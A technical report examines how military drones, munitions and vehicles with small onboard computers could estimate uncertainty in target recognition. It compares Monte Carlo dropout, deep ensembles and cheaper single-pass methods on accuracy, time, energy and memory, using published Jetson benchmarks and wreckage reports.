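# Size, weight and power limits on uncertainty estimation in military edge perception

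## How does a target-recognition network signal that a target is unfamiliar?

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor images and sorts them by type. Armed forces want it on drones, guided munitions and ground vehicles, with images from a video camera, a thermal imager or a radar. The software usually sorts with a neural network, a program whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled example images. Uncertainty estimation adds a second output, a number for how far to trust the label. That number matters most when the target is unfamiliar, meaning that its type was absent from the training data. In machine-learning papers, such a target is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

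Limited computing power is part of the difficulty. Size, weight and power (SWaP) constraints limit the size of the computer a platform can carry, but the two best-known ways of estimating uncertainty run a network several times on each image. Each run is called a forward pass.

### Why the network always names a known type

A network that recognises ten vehicle types produces ten final scores, one per type. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. No output represents "none of these". *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising classes outside the training list, writes the network's output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of type y given the image x and given that the true type is on the list C. A network trained on five armoured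 vehicles will therefore divide the whole probability among those five even when shown a bulldozer.

A common technique, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), is to set a threshold on the highest probability and reject whatever falls below it. This relies on the network spreading probability across the known types when a target is unfamiliar, but training constrains the scores only where there are training images. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches what can happen elsewhere, for two classes. Beyond the data, the score curve continues in the direction it was heading, so the gap between the classes can keep widening, and softmax converts a wide gap into near-certainty. A gap of 2 gives the leading class 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. In the sketch, a point far from all the training data gets probability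 1.

*COSTARR* (2025) describes another cause of the same error. The last layer shrinks the features that do not help to identify a given class. Unfamiliar objects often produce odd values in those features, and the shrinking keeps these values from showing in the final score.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested the threshold on real military vehicles using MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten vehicle types. They trained a network on five types: a self-propelled howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car and two personnel carriers. They then tested it on 3,502 images of all ten types. The other five were two tanks, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun. The highest softmax value separated the trained types from the untrained ones fairly well. When they trained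 on the other five types instead, the highest softmax value no longer separated the two groups well, although the best threshold hardly changed.

They chose that threshold using the correct answers for all the test images, so a badly set threshold does not explain the failure. A fielded system would do worse because, as Lee and Kim point out, designers normally tune the threshold on a few test samples, and it becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown target appear.

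A type the network was trained on can also be unfamiliar when seen from an angle missing from its training images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types taken at several depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). When no type had training images within 45° of the test angle, the network was right 22.4% of the time. When most types had images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the well-covered types. The network had seen those few types at other angles, so they were not wholly new, but I expect it would also tend to assign a wholly new type to the well-covered ones.

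Shaya's other main result limits what evidence from MSTAR can show, including Lee and Kim's. Shaya blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle, and the network still named the right type 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The ground around each vehicle therefore indicates its type, so a detector of unfamiliar vehicles tested on the same images may partly be responding to unfamiliar ground.

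### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a detector

A low-confidence output can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as a known tank behind a hedge or two trucks that look alike at long range, and more training data would not reduce it. An unfamiliar target produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and can be reduced by adding more. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, describes epistemic uncertainty on the battlefield as a shortage of relevant, good-quality images from the place where the system operates.

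Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and input features chosen.

Near unfamiliar targets, such as a new variant of a known tank, resemble a class the network was trained on, while far ones resemble none. Near ones are generally harder to recognize as unfamiliar, and they may well be more common in military use because armies modify vehicles more often than they design new ones.

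One standard measure of uncertainty estimates is calibration, or how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated network correctly labels 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a network that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is calibrated but still performs poorly. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that even after engineers correct a network's confidence scale on familiar data, the network can be confidently wrong when the data change.

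Two other measures assess how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. With so few images, catching 95% means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 0.4. That threshold also flags the familiar image that scored 0.6, so FPR95 is 25%.

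If one target in twenty is unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 25% raises about five false flags for every true one. AUROC doesn't show this because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a fielded system has to use one. For this reason, Lee and Kim reported both measures along with accuracy at a threshold set using the training data. Papers also differ on whether they count familiar or unfamiliar inputs as the "positives" in FPR95, so their figures may not be comparable.

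### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. Each training step switches off a random set of the network's units, which discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. In use, run T forward passes on the same image, each with a fresh random set of units switched off.
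3. Average the T softmax outputs and take the average as the prediction.
4. Measure how much the T outputs differ, and take the spread as the uncertainty.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a model (a deep Gaussian process) whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fixed values. Each pass through the network with dropout left on amounts to one draw from the weights that fit the training data reasonably well. The draws should give similar answers for inputs where training images are plentiful, but little constrains them to agree on inputs far from those images.

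One demonstration used a network trained on handwritten digits and 12 images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. Each image went through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax value of the leading digit could vary between passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Any single pass might have labelled an image 5 with near-certainty, and only comparing the passes showed that the network was uncertain.

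Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for plotting but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) uses 100 passes per image to sort images into four classes with a standard image network that has one dropout layer. It takes the mean of the passes as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

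Monte Carlo dropout needs no second network and works on any model already trained with dropout. Its weakness is that all the draws stay close to one trained solution. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, where an unfamiliar target lies. The dropout rate also sets both the strength of regularisation in training and the size of the reported uncertainty.

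### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, dropped the Bayesian machinery and trained several networks outright:

1. Set up M networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one that is best on average when the stated probabilities match the true ones. The usual classification loss qualifies.
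3. In use, run all M networks on the image and average their softmax outputs with equal weight.
4. Measure how much the M outputs differ.

The networks can also be trained on copies of the images perturbed slightly to raise the loss, which helped on some datasets and made little difference on others. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is standard with other kinds of ensemble, made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights already made the networks differ enough.

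Ensembles work well mostly because their member networks differ. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues showing that networks with different starting weights settle into distinct solutions. These solutions all fit the training data but may behave differently on other inputs. An ensemble samples several of them, while dropout passes sample only the neighbourhood of one.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar classes by training on handwritten digits and testing on letters. As the number of networks grew, the ensemble's uncertainty on the letters rose much faster than that of dropout with the same number of passes, and dropout still confidently labelled some letters as digits. Later independent benchmarks have made deep ensembles the usual standard of comparison, though Gillis and Trappenberg note that their advantage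 narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks. Ensembles also improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

The letter test also showed a failure that matters for unfamiliar targets that resemble known ones. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. Every network had learned the same thing about upright strokes, so they all gave the same wrong answer.

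### Turning several outputs into one number

Both procedures leave a handful of probability lists, which the system must boil down to a score. The usual starting point is entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. For a list p over the classes c,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

with the sum over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equal. The natural logarithm gives it in units called nats. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged output p̄. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual outputs p₁ to p_M:

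MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)]

Gillis and Trappenberg describe the standard reading of an ensemble's uncertainty: predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average member entropy. It is zero when every member is unsure in the same way. It is large when each member is sure of a different class, because the average prediction is then spread out while the individual predictions are not.

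Take three members and two classes, tank and truck. Each pair gives the probability of tank, then of truck.

| Outputs of the three members | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

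The first two rows have the same average, so their highest probability and predictive entropy are also the same. An unfamiliar target would ideally produce the first row. A known vehicle half hidden by smoke might produce the second, and further training would not help much. Flagging on predictive entropy alone would therefore fill the queue with murky pictures of familiar vehicles.

If all three networks in an ensemble call a new armoured vehicle a tank with 90% confidence, they do not disagree, so a score based on their disagreement will not flag the vehicle as unfamiliar.

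Mutual information has a weakness too, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to work by Wimmer and colleagues. It can be low even when members disagree, if each member is itself unsure. If the first row is replaced with (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), mutual information drops to 0.013, although the first and last members still favor different classes. Researchers have proposed measures that compare members pair by pair, but these take more arithmetic, and some become unstable when a member gives a class almost no probability. Entropy and mutual information are still the standard measures.

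### What a flag is for

When the uncertainty score exceeds the threshold, the system flags the target, and the simplest response is to withhold the label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest accepting the network's label only when its confidence is above a chosen level, and otherwise relying on a human or a simpler model. The system then labels fewer targets but should get a larger share of them right, provided the uncertainty score is reliable.

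A drone can also look at the target again from another angle. In Shaya's radar experiments, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, so flying to an angle closer to the training data could improve accuracy substantially. This helps when the vehicle is a known type seen from a poorly covered angle. A wholly unfamiliar vehicle is unfamiliar from every angle, so a second look can only help confirm the flag.

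The remaining response is to refer the image to an operator, who needs to know how sure the system is. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021), Tarek Abdelzaher, academic lead of an Army research alliance on networked battlefield devices, contrasted neural networks with old radar screens. Radar operators knew what a dot meant, but with a neural network it is not always clear why the system takes something for a tank instead of a civilian, or how confident it is.

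Moore proposes that when a network becomes uncertain about a particular enemy tank, the command-and-control system should receive an alert. Soldiers would then collect and label new images of that tank and retrain the network on them. His paper is conceptual and includes no field trial. He observes that most systems at the tactical edge, where units are fighting, do not estimate uncertainty.

Referral depends on a working radio link. The Army laboratory's account of its research lists disrupted links, destroyed platforms and sensors that feed in bad data among the ordinary conditions of a hostile environment. A munition out of contact can use only the first two responses, and it has to compute the flag on the processor it carries.

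## How much computing can drones, munitions and vehicles carry?

Most of the computers investigators have documented on small drones and munitions are commercial modules about the size of a credit card that draw between 7 and 40 watts. An NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, draws up to 350 watts.

### How the limits are linked

Size, weight and power limits are linked, so using up one usually uses up the others. Each calculation takes energy, and a battery-powered drone has to lift its own battery. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so a faster chip needs a larger heat sink or a fan. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimate that packaging can multiply a chip's weight by ten. At that ratio, a 24-gram module would weigh 240 grams once packaged, nearly as much as the lightest drones in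 their study, which weigh 250 grams at takeoff.

Suppose, to take round numbers for illustration, that a 1.5 kg quadcopter draws 150 W to hover and can fly for 30 minutes. A 15 W computer would take about 9% of the total power and shorten the flight to about 27 minutes. The motors also have to lift the computer. Hovering power rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so 100 grams of module, circuit board and heat sink would add roughly another 15 W and cut the flight to 25 minutes. A fixed-wing drone of the same weight needs much less power to stay in the air, so the computer's 15 W would take a larger share of the total.

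Heat also limits how fast a module can run. A data sheet from Connect Tech, a hardware supplier, lists an allowed chip temperature range of −25 °C to 90 °C for the widely used Jetson Orin NX module. The chip reaches the upper limit sooner in a closed airframe on a hot day, and the module then has to slow down. Flaherty (2025), in *Board behaviour*, writes that boards for uncrewed vehicles need soldered-down processors and memory to survive vibration, and that buyers may need the same part to stay available for decades.

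Memory is also limited. The H100 has 80 GB of dedicated memory, while small modules have 8 or 16 GB, which the operating system, the video and every neural network share. Cost matters most for munitions, which destroy their computers when used. Price information is patchy. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the module in one Russian strike drone without specifying the exact version. Tanna TechBiz's *Nvidia Jetson Orin NX 16GB Module*, an Indian reseller's listing from around the start of 2026, gives a price of 62,910 rupees, or about $700, for a more powerful one.

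### Why a distant computer is no substitute

Sending the images to a larger computer elsewhere would avoid most of these limits if the radio link held. Miller and Lohn describe TITAN, an American programme that plans to use ground vehicles as mobile data centres for other units' sensors. An enemy who destroys or jams such a hub disables the AI on every device that depends on it. Radio traffic can also give away a soldier's position.

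Sending images to a remote computer adds delay even when the link works. Rey, Bernardos and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models*, sent drone video from Madrid to a cloud computer in London and ran the same detector on a small local board. The cloud computer processed an image in 6.8 milliseconds, against 32.6 for the board, but with communication included the cloud took 348 milliseconds and the board 35. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 10 metres in 348 milliseconds. The paper names the local board as an Orin Nano, but 35 milliseconds matches its result for the faster Orin NX. The Orin Nano took 49 milliseconds, which is still about seven times faster than the cloud.

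*Target Recognition in SAR Images with Low-SWAP Processing Hardware* (Lane, Holmes and Lamont-Smith, 2023) suggests processing the image on board and transmitting only a short description of each detected object as a compromise when links are weak. An uncertainty score would add very little to the length of such a message.

### What the platforms carry

Armed forces seldom publish the specifications of their onboard computers, so much of the public evidence comes from wreckage in Ukraine. DroneXL (2026) counted 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapons in Ukrainian military intelligence's database. The computers listed there are often NVIDIA Jetsons, small boards that each combine a processor, a graphics chip and memory. NVIDIA says it does not design them for military use.

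| Module | Power at launch | Memory | Board size | Peak speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 10–20 W | 16 GB | 70 × 45 mm | 21 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 7–15 W | 8 GB | 70 × 45 mm | 40 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 10–25 W | 16 GB | 70 × 45 mm | 100 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (32 GB) | 15–40 W | 32 GB | 100 × 87 mm | 200 |

These figures come from Miller and Lohn and from NVIDIA. NVIDIA has since raised the listed maximum power to 25 W for the Orin Nano and 40 W for the Orin NX. The Orin NX can now perform 157 trillion operations per second, according to press reports. If it reaches that speed at 40 W, it still performs about 4 trillion operations per second for each watt, so the extra speed comes entirely from extra power.

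**Small drones and munitions.** The Klin, a Russian strike drone with a 1.9-metre wingspan and a warhead of up to 5 kg, carries a Jetson TX2, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*. Miller and Lohn list that older module at 7.5 to 15 W, with 8 GB of memory. The S-71M, at the large end of the class, is an air-launched missile with a 250 kg warhead and a 300 km range. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the module in its wreckage as a 16 GB Orin NX, which also fits in a far smaller drone.

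What these computers do in flight is less certain. Ukrainian intelligence said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the S-71M (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). HotHardware goes further and describes automatic target detection through a Chinese camera, but Levytska places that camera in a different weapon, a jet-powered attack drone.

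Accounts of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, also conflict. The Institute for Science and International Security says the Lancet's Jetson module lets it seek and track objects autonomously. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), an operator guides the Lancet in real time, and Russia is still trying to add autonomous targeting. None of these reports mentions uncertainty estimation, and a list of components could not show whether a system performs it.

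Larger aircraft can carry more weight, but they don't always have better computers. Miller and Lohn class the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, as medium-sized. Captured examples had such weak processors that most AI models would not run on them, and replacing the processor would probably mean re-engineering part of the drone. In principle, an AGX Orin would suit an aircraft of this size better. Battery power still rules out data-centre chips in the medium class, whereas a large aircraft's engines can drive generators. Militaries do not generally disclose what computers their large drones and crewed aircraft use for target recognition, so I would treat any wattage quoted for this class as a guess.

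The best figures for ground vehicles are civilian. Tesla set a 100 W limit for its self-driving chip because the computer runs on a supply separate from the battery that drives the car. Miller and Lohn list the finished chip at 36 W, with 8 GB of memory. Each car carries two in case one fails. Waymo says its driverless taxis use "server-grade" graphics chips but has not released specifications. Armoured vehicles could presumably power and cool more computing than cars can, but their computers also have to handle several cameras at once, and their specifications are mostly undisclosed.

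### Measured speed on small boards

Peak operations per second are a poor guide to how fast a network will run, so tests on the boards themselves matter more. Lane and colleagues describe one of the few public tests with military targets, run by the British defence company QinetiQ. They chose the Jetson Xavier NX after reviewing the available low-power boards, citing its 24-gram weight, 10 to 15 W power draw, low cost and software support. They then pasted radar images of three armoured vehicle types from the MSTAR dataset into QinetiQ's own radar images of the English countryside.

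Lane and colleagues tested how well three families of detector found and classified the vehicles. Two of them, RetinaNet and EfficientDet, ran about half as fast on the board as on a rented cloud machine. YOLOv5 was the fastest on the cloud machine, but on the board its small version was about 4 times slower than the others and its largest version about 35 times slower. This was a software problem, because YOLOv5 could not use one of the board's parallel-processing interfaces. YOLOv5 was the most accurate, however. Its small version scored 0.965 for mean average precision (a combined measure of finding and classifying targets, with a maximum of 1), against 0.930 for RetinaNet and 0.901 for EfficientDet. The study did not cover energy use.

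The Xavier NX is now a generation old. NVIDIA advertised its successor, the Orin NX, as five times as fast, but in NVIDIA's own launch tests on five networks it was 2.1 times as fast on average. NVIDIA expected better software to bring that closer to 3.1 times.

Rey and colleagues tested newer boards and also measured their power use. They trained the nano and small versions of YOLOv8 to find a wheeled robot in indoor drone images, then ran both on two Jetson boards, the Orin Nano and Orin NX, and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap general-purpose computer. The Jetson results below use 16-bit numbers, and the Raspberry Pi results use 32-bit numbers, the only format that worked on that board.

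| Board | Detector | Images per second, detector alone | Power | Energy per image | Images per second, full video system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8 nano | 40.0 | 7.4 W | 0.21 J | 20.1 |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8 small | 37.9 | 7.8 W | 0.30 J | 20.2 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8 nano | 58.8 | 10.9 W | 0.20 J | 29.3 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8 small | 48.2 | 12.8 W | 0.28 J | 28.5 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLOv8 nano | 8.5 | 5.4 W | 0.74 J | not completed |
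| Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLOv8 small | 7.3 | 5.4 W | 1.50 J | not completed |

The paper labels its power column in watt-seconds, but its energy figures are consistent with that column only if the unit is watts. The energy figures exceed power divided by speed because they come from a separate one-minute run that included loading and other delays.

The Raspberry Pi drew the least power but used the most energy because it took so long to process each image. With the small detector, it used five times as much energy per image as the Orin Nano. Wattage alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a board. In the full video system, the Raspberry Pi's delays made the drone's control unstable, and Rey and colleagues abandoned the test.

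Speeds on the Jetson boards fell by about 40 to 50% in the full system, because receiving the video and sending back the results also take time. The video reached the boards through a ground station, so the test only approximates a computer fed by a camera beside it. The speeds are one divided by the time each image took from start to finish, so a system that began one image before finishing the last could process more images per second.

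### What else needs the same computer

A detector usually shares its small computer with other programs, which may track targets between frames, steer, navigate and compress video for the operator. iHLS's *How a Pocket-Sized AI Module Supercharges Drones* describes a 100-gram commercial unit that combines flight control, target tracking and video processing at 30 frames per second, though these are the vendor's claims.

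Jamming adds to the computing load. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U, a Russian strike drone with a Jetson Orin, has a single satellite-navigation unit and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. If so, navigation takes the most computing where the radio link is least likely to work and the drone would most need its own uncertainty score.

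Real-time object detection can leave a drone's computer too little time for uncertainty estimates that need repeated forward passes. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects from drones, cites 20 images per second as the usual minimum for real-time work below 30 km/h, which allows 50 milliseconds per image. In Rey and colleagues' full system, the small YOLOv8 took 49 milliseconds on the Orin Nano, leaving no time for a second pass. On the Orin NX it took 35 milliseconds, leaving 15, but another pass would take about 18. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, or an ensemble of five networks, is well beyond either board at 20 images per second unless the designers change something else.

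Designers could use a larger module. The LAF-YOLOv10 detector takes 41 milliseconds per image on the Orin Nano, at a peak of 11.4 W, and only about 15 milliseconds on the AGX Orin. The AGX Orin would have time for three passes, not counting the time needed for video and navigation, but it is bigger and can draw more power.

Designers could make room for uncertainty estimation by shrinking the detector. The smallest YOLOv7 model needs about 60 times fewer calculations than the largest, but Miller and Lohn found that its average precision on a standard set of everyday photographs was 38.7%, compared with about 57% for the largest. A drone with the smaller detector would miss or mislabel more of the kinds of targets it was trained to recognize.

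## What do repeated forward passes cost on an onboard computer?

Each extra forward pass takes about as much computation as the first. An ensemble of ten networks therefore needs about ten times the computation of one network, and it takes about ten times as long on a board that runs the passes one after another.

### The scaling rule

A forward pass is a fixed list of multiplications and additions. In most networks the length of the list depends on the size of the image and not on what it shows, so every pass takes roughly the same time and energy. Monte Carlo dropout works through the list T times with one set of weights. An ensemble of N networks works through N lists, each with its own weights. Averaging the outputs and computing their entropy takes a handful of operations per class, which is negligible beside the millions or billions in a pass. Relative to a single network, the costs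 per image are:

| Method | Operations, time and energy | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one pass | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T passes | T | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, N networks | N | N |

Repeated passes increase power draw much less than delay, because the same chip runs them one after another. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the energy per image grows with the delay. Working memory need not grow, since each pass can overwrite the previous one's intermediate results.

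*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, reports that one image network needs 23.3 billion operations per image, compared with 232.7 billion with Monte Carlo dropout and 93.1 billion as a deep ensemble. These increases of about ten and four times would be expected from ten passes and four ensemble members if computation grows in proportion to the number of passes.

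On small processors, the reported time for an ensemble of ten networks is also ten times that for one. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025), a Heidelberg doctoral thesis, gives timings for two Arm processors, one of them the Cortex-A76 found in the Raspberry Pi 5. On that chip, LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, took 2.55 ms to process 128 images, and an ensemble of ten took 25.49 ms. The ratio is ten, to within rounding, in all eight of the thesis's comparisons, so Klein may have multiplied the single network's time instead of timing the ensemble.

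Software affects run time about as much as the number of passes does. When Klein tuned the code for the Cortex-A76 with a compiler, the run time of a single LeNet-5 fell from 26.5 ms to 2.55 ms, so ten tuned networks ran slightly faster than one untuned network. A vendor's claim that an ensemble "runs in real time" therefore means little without the run time of a single network under the same software.

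### When the rule overstates the cost

Processing several inputs together, called batching, is often faster than processing them in turn. It helps when a single image leaves part of the chip idle. Klein timed a version of LeNet-5 with ten output layers on the Cortex-A76 at several batch sizes. One image took 0.27 ms and a batch of 16 took 0.46 ms, only 1.7 times as long. A batch of 128 took more than six times as long as a batch of 16, because by then the chip had little idle capacity left.

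With dropout, the software can copy the image T times, give each copy its own random set of switched-off units, and send the copies through the network as one batch. The intermediate results for all the copies must be in memory at the same time, so working memory grows with T. Ensemble members cannot share an ordinary batch because each has different weights.

A detector processing full-size images may leave little of a small board's computing capacity idle, but the smallest detectors probably leave some. In tests by Rey and colleagues on the Jetson Orin Nano, the small version of YOLOv8 ran only 5% slower than the nano version, although it is a larger network. Ten batched dropout passes of the nano version might therefore take less than ten times as long as one pass, and a buyer could check this in an afternoon.

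Reusing the early layers can save much more. Most image networks have a large backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a smaller head, which turns the features into labels and boxes. If dropout acts only in the head, every pass produces the same backbone features, so the software can compute them once and repeat the head alone. If the head accounts for a share s of the time of a full pass, T repeats cost

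1 + (T − 1) × s

times a single pass. With ten repeats and a head that takes 10% of the time, the total is 1.9 passes instead of ten.

How much computation a shared backbone saves depends on the size of the head. Klein found that putting ten output layers on one LeNet-5 backbone raised the operation count by only 2.7%, while the same change tripled the count in a tiny network with two hidden layers.

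The detection head can take up much of an object detector's running time. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the speed of three detectors when only the head was run ten times with dropout. RetinaNet, a family Lane and colleagues ran on a Jetson Xavier NX, slowed from 40 images a second to 6. Two detectors for laser-scanner data slowed less, SECOND from 24 to 11 and PointPillar from 40 to 15. By the formula, these speeds imply that the head takes about 63% of RetinaNet's time, 13% of SECOND's and 19% of PointPillar's. Detection performance stopped improving noticeably after five runs, so five would be enough. By the formula, RetinaNet would then run at about 11 images a second, less than a third of its normal speed.

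*Object Detection in Aerial Images with Uncertainty-Aware Graph Network* (2022) uses the same shortcut on aerial images. It repeats only the last steps of the Faster R-CNN detector and describes the added overhead as minimal. The RetinaNet figures are a reason to time any other detector before assuming the same of it.

### Measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin

The most complete recent measurements come from *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026), a study of depth estimation. A depth network estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows in a single camera image, which lets a small robot avoid obstacles without a laser scanner. The study ran its networks on a Jetson AGX Orin in its 30 W mode, using 224-by-224-pixel images, and averaged the results over 100 indoor video sequences.

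The two designs are Monodepth2, which is built on the standard image network ResNet-50, and FastDepth, a much lighter network meant for small computers. The table shows the resources one network uses and how much uncertainty estimation adds.

| | Monodepth2 | FastDepth |
|---|---|---|
| One network: time | 27 ms | 12 ms |
| One network: memory | 138.3 MB | 15.8 MB |
| Ensemble of ten: added time | 252 ms | 112 ms |
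| Ensemble of ten: added energy | 1,857 mJ | 608 mJ |
| Ensemble of ten: added memory | 1,245 MB | 142.6 MB |
| Noise output only: added time | 2 ms | under 1 ms |
| Noise output only: added energy | 10 mJ | 2 mJ |

The added memory almost exactly equals nine extra copies of the weights. Nine extra passes of Monodepth2 should take 243 ms, and the measured time is 4% higher. The ensemble drew 7.4 W, well inside the board's limit. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute about 90% of the total energy to the uncertainty estimate, so a full ensemble estimate uses about 2 J and a single pass about 0.2 J, which is close to what Rey and colleagues measured per image for the smallest YOLOv8 detector on an Orin NX.

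One Monodepth2 network takes 27 ms per image, or about 37 images a second. The ensemble takes 279 ms, which cuts the rate to 3.6. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers about 0.5 m per estimate with the single network and 5.6 m with the ensemble. An ensemble of the lighter FastDepth takes 124 ms, or 2.5 m of flight, which is still too slow to process 20 images a second. At that rate, the board has time for only four FastDepth networks, if it does nothing else.

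A designer could not recover the lost speed by supplying more power. Producing 37 ensemble estimates a second at 2 J each would take about 76 W, but the 32 GB AGX Orin module is rated for at most 40 W.

On boards of this class, inference time limits the number of networks long before memory does. Ten Monodepth2 networks take about 1.4 GB, or 17% of the memory on an Orin Nano.

### What the energy bought

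Sudhakar and colleagues also scored the uncertainty estimates. They trained Monodepth2 on one collection of indoor scenes and tested it on another, so the test rooms were unfamiliar. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- The **ensemble** had ten networks, each of which also gave an estimate of the noise in its own answer.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** used ten passes of one such network.
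- The **evidential** network learned, through a special training loss, to output its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass.
- The **aleatoric** network gave only the noise estimate, also in a single pass.

The main score was negative log-likelihood. Each method states a predicted depth and a variance v, which says how far off the prediction might be. For a pixel whose true depth differs from the prediction by an error of d metres, the score is

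d² / 2v + ½ ln(2πv)

and lower is better. Take an error of 0.5 m. A network that gave a standard deviation of 0.5 m scores 0.73, while one that gave 0.1 m scores 11.1. The score therefore punishes confident mistakes severely, which suits a system whose operators most need warning of exactly those.

The evaluation also used two measures of calibration error, for which zero is perfect. One uses the predicted probability that the true depth lies within 25% of the predicted depth, and the other uses the predicted probability that the true depth lies below various levels. The likelihood scores have 95% confidence intervals.

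| Method | Added energy | Added memory | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error (within 25%) | Calibration error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 ± 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 3.87 ± 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Evidential | 30 mJ | 0.03 MB | 3.51 ± 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Aleatoric | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 ± 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

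Dropout used as much energy as the ensemble and was far worse on likelihood. On these figures, its nine extra passes made it hardly better than the aleatoric network, which used less than 1% of the energy. The two had the same calibration errors, and their likelihood intervals overlap. The evidential network used 30 mJ and did at least as well as dropout on all three scores.

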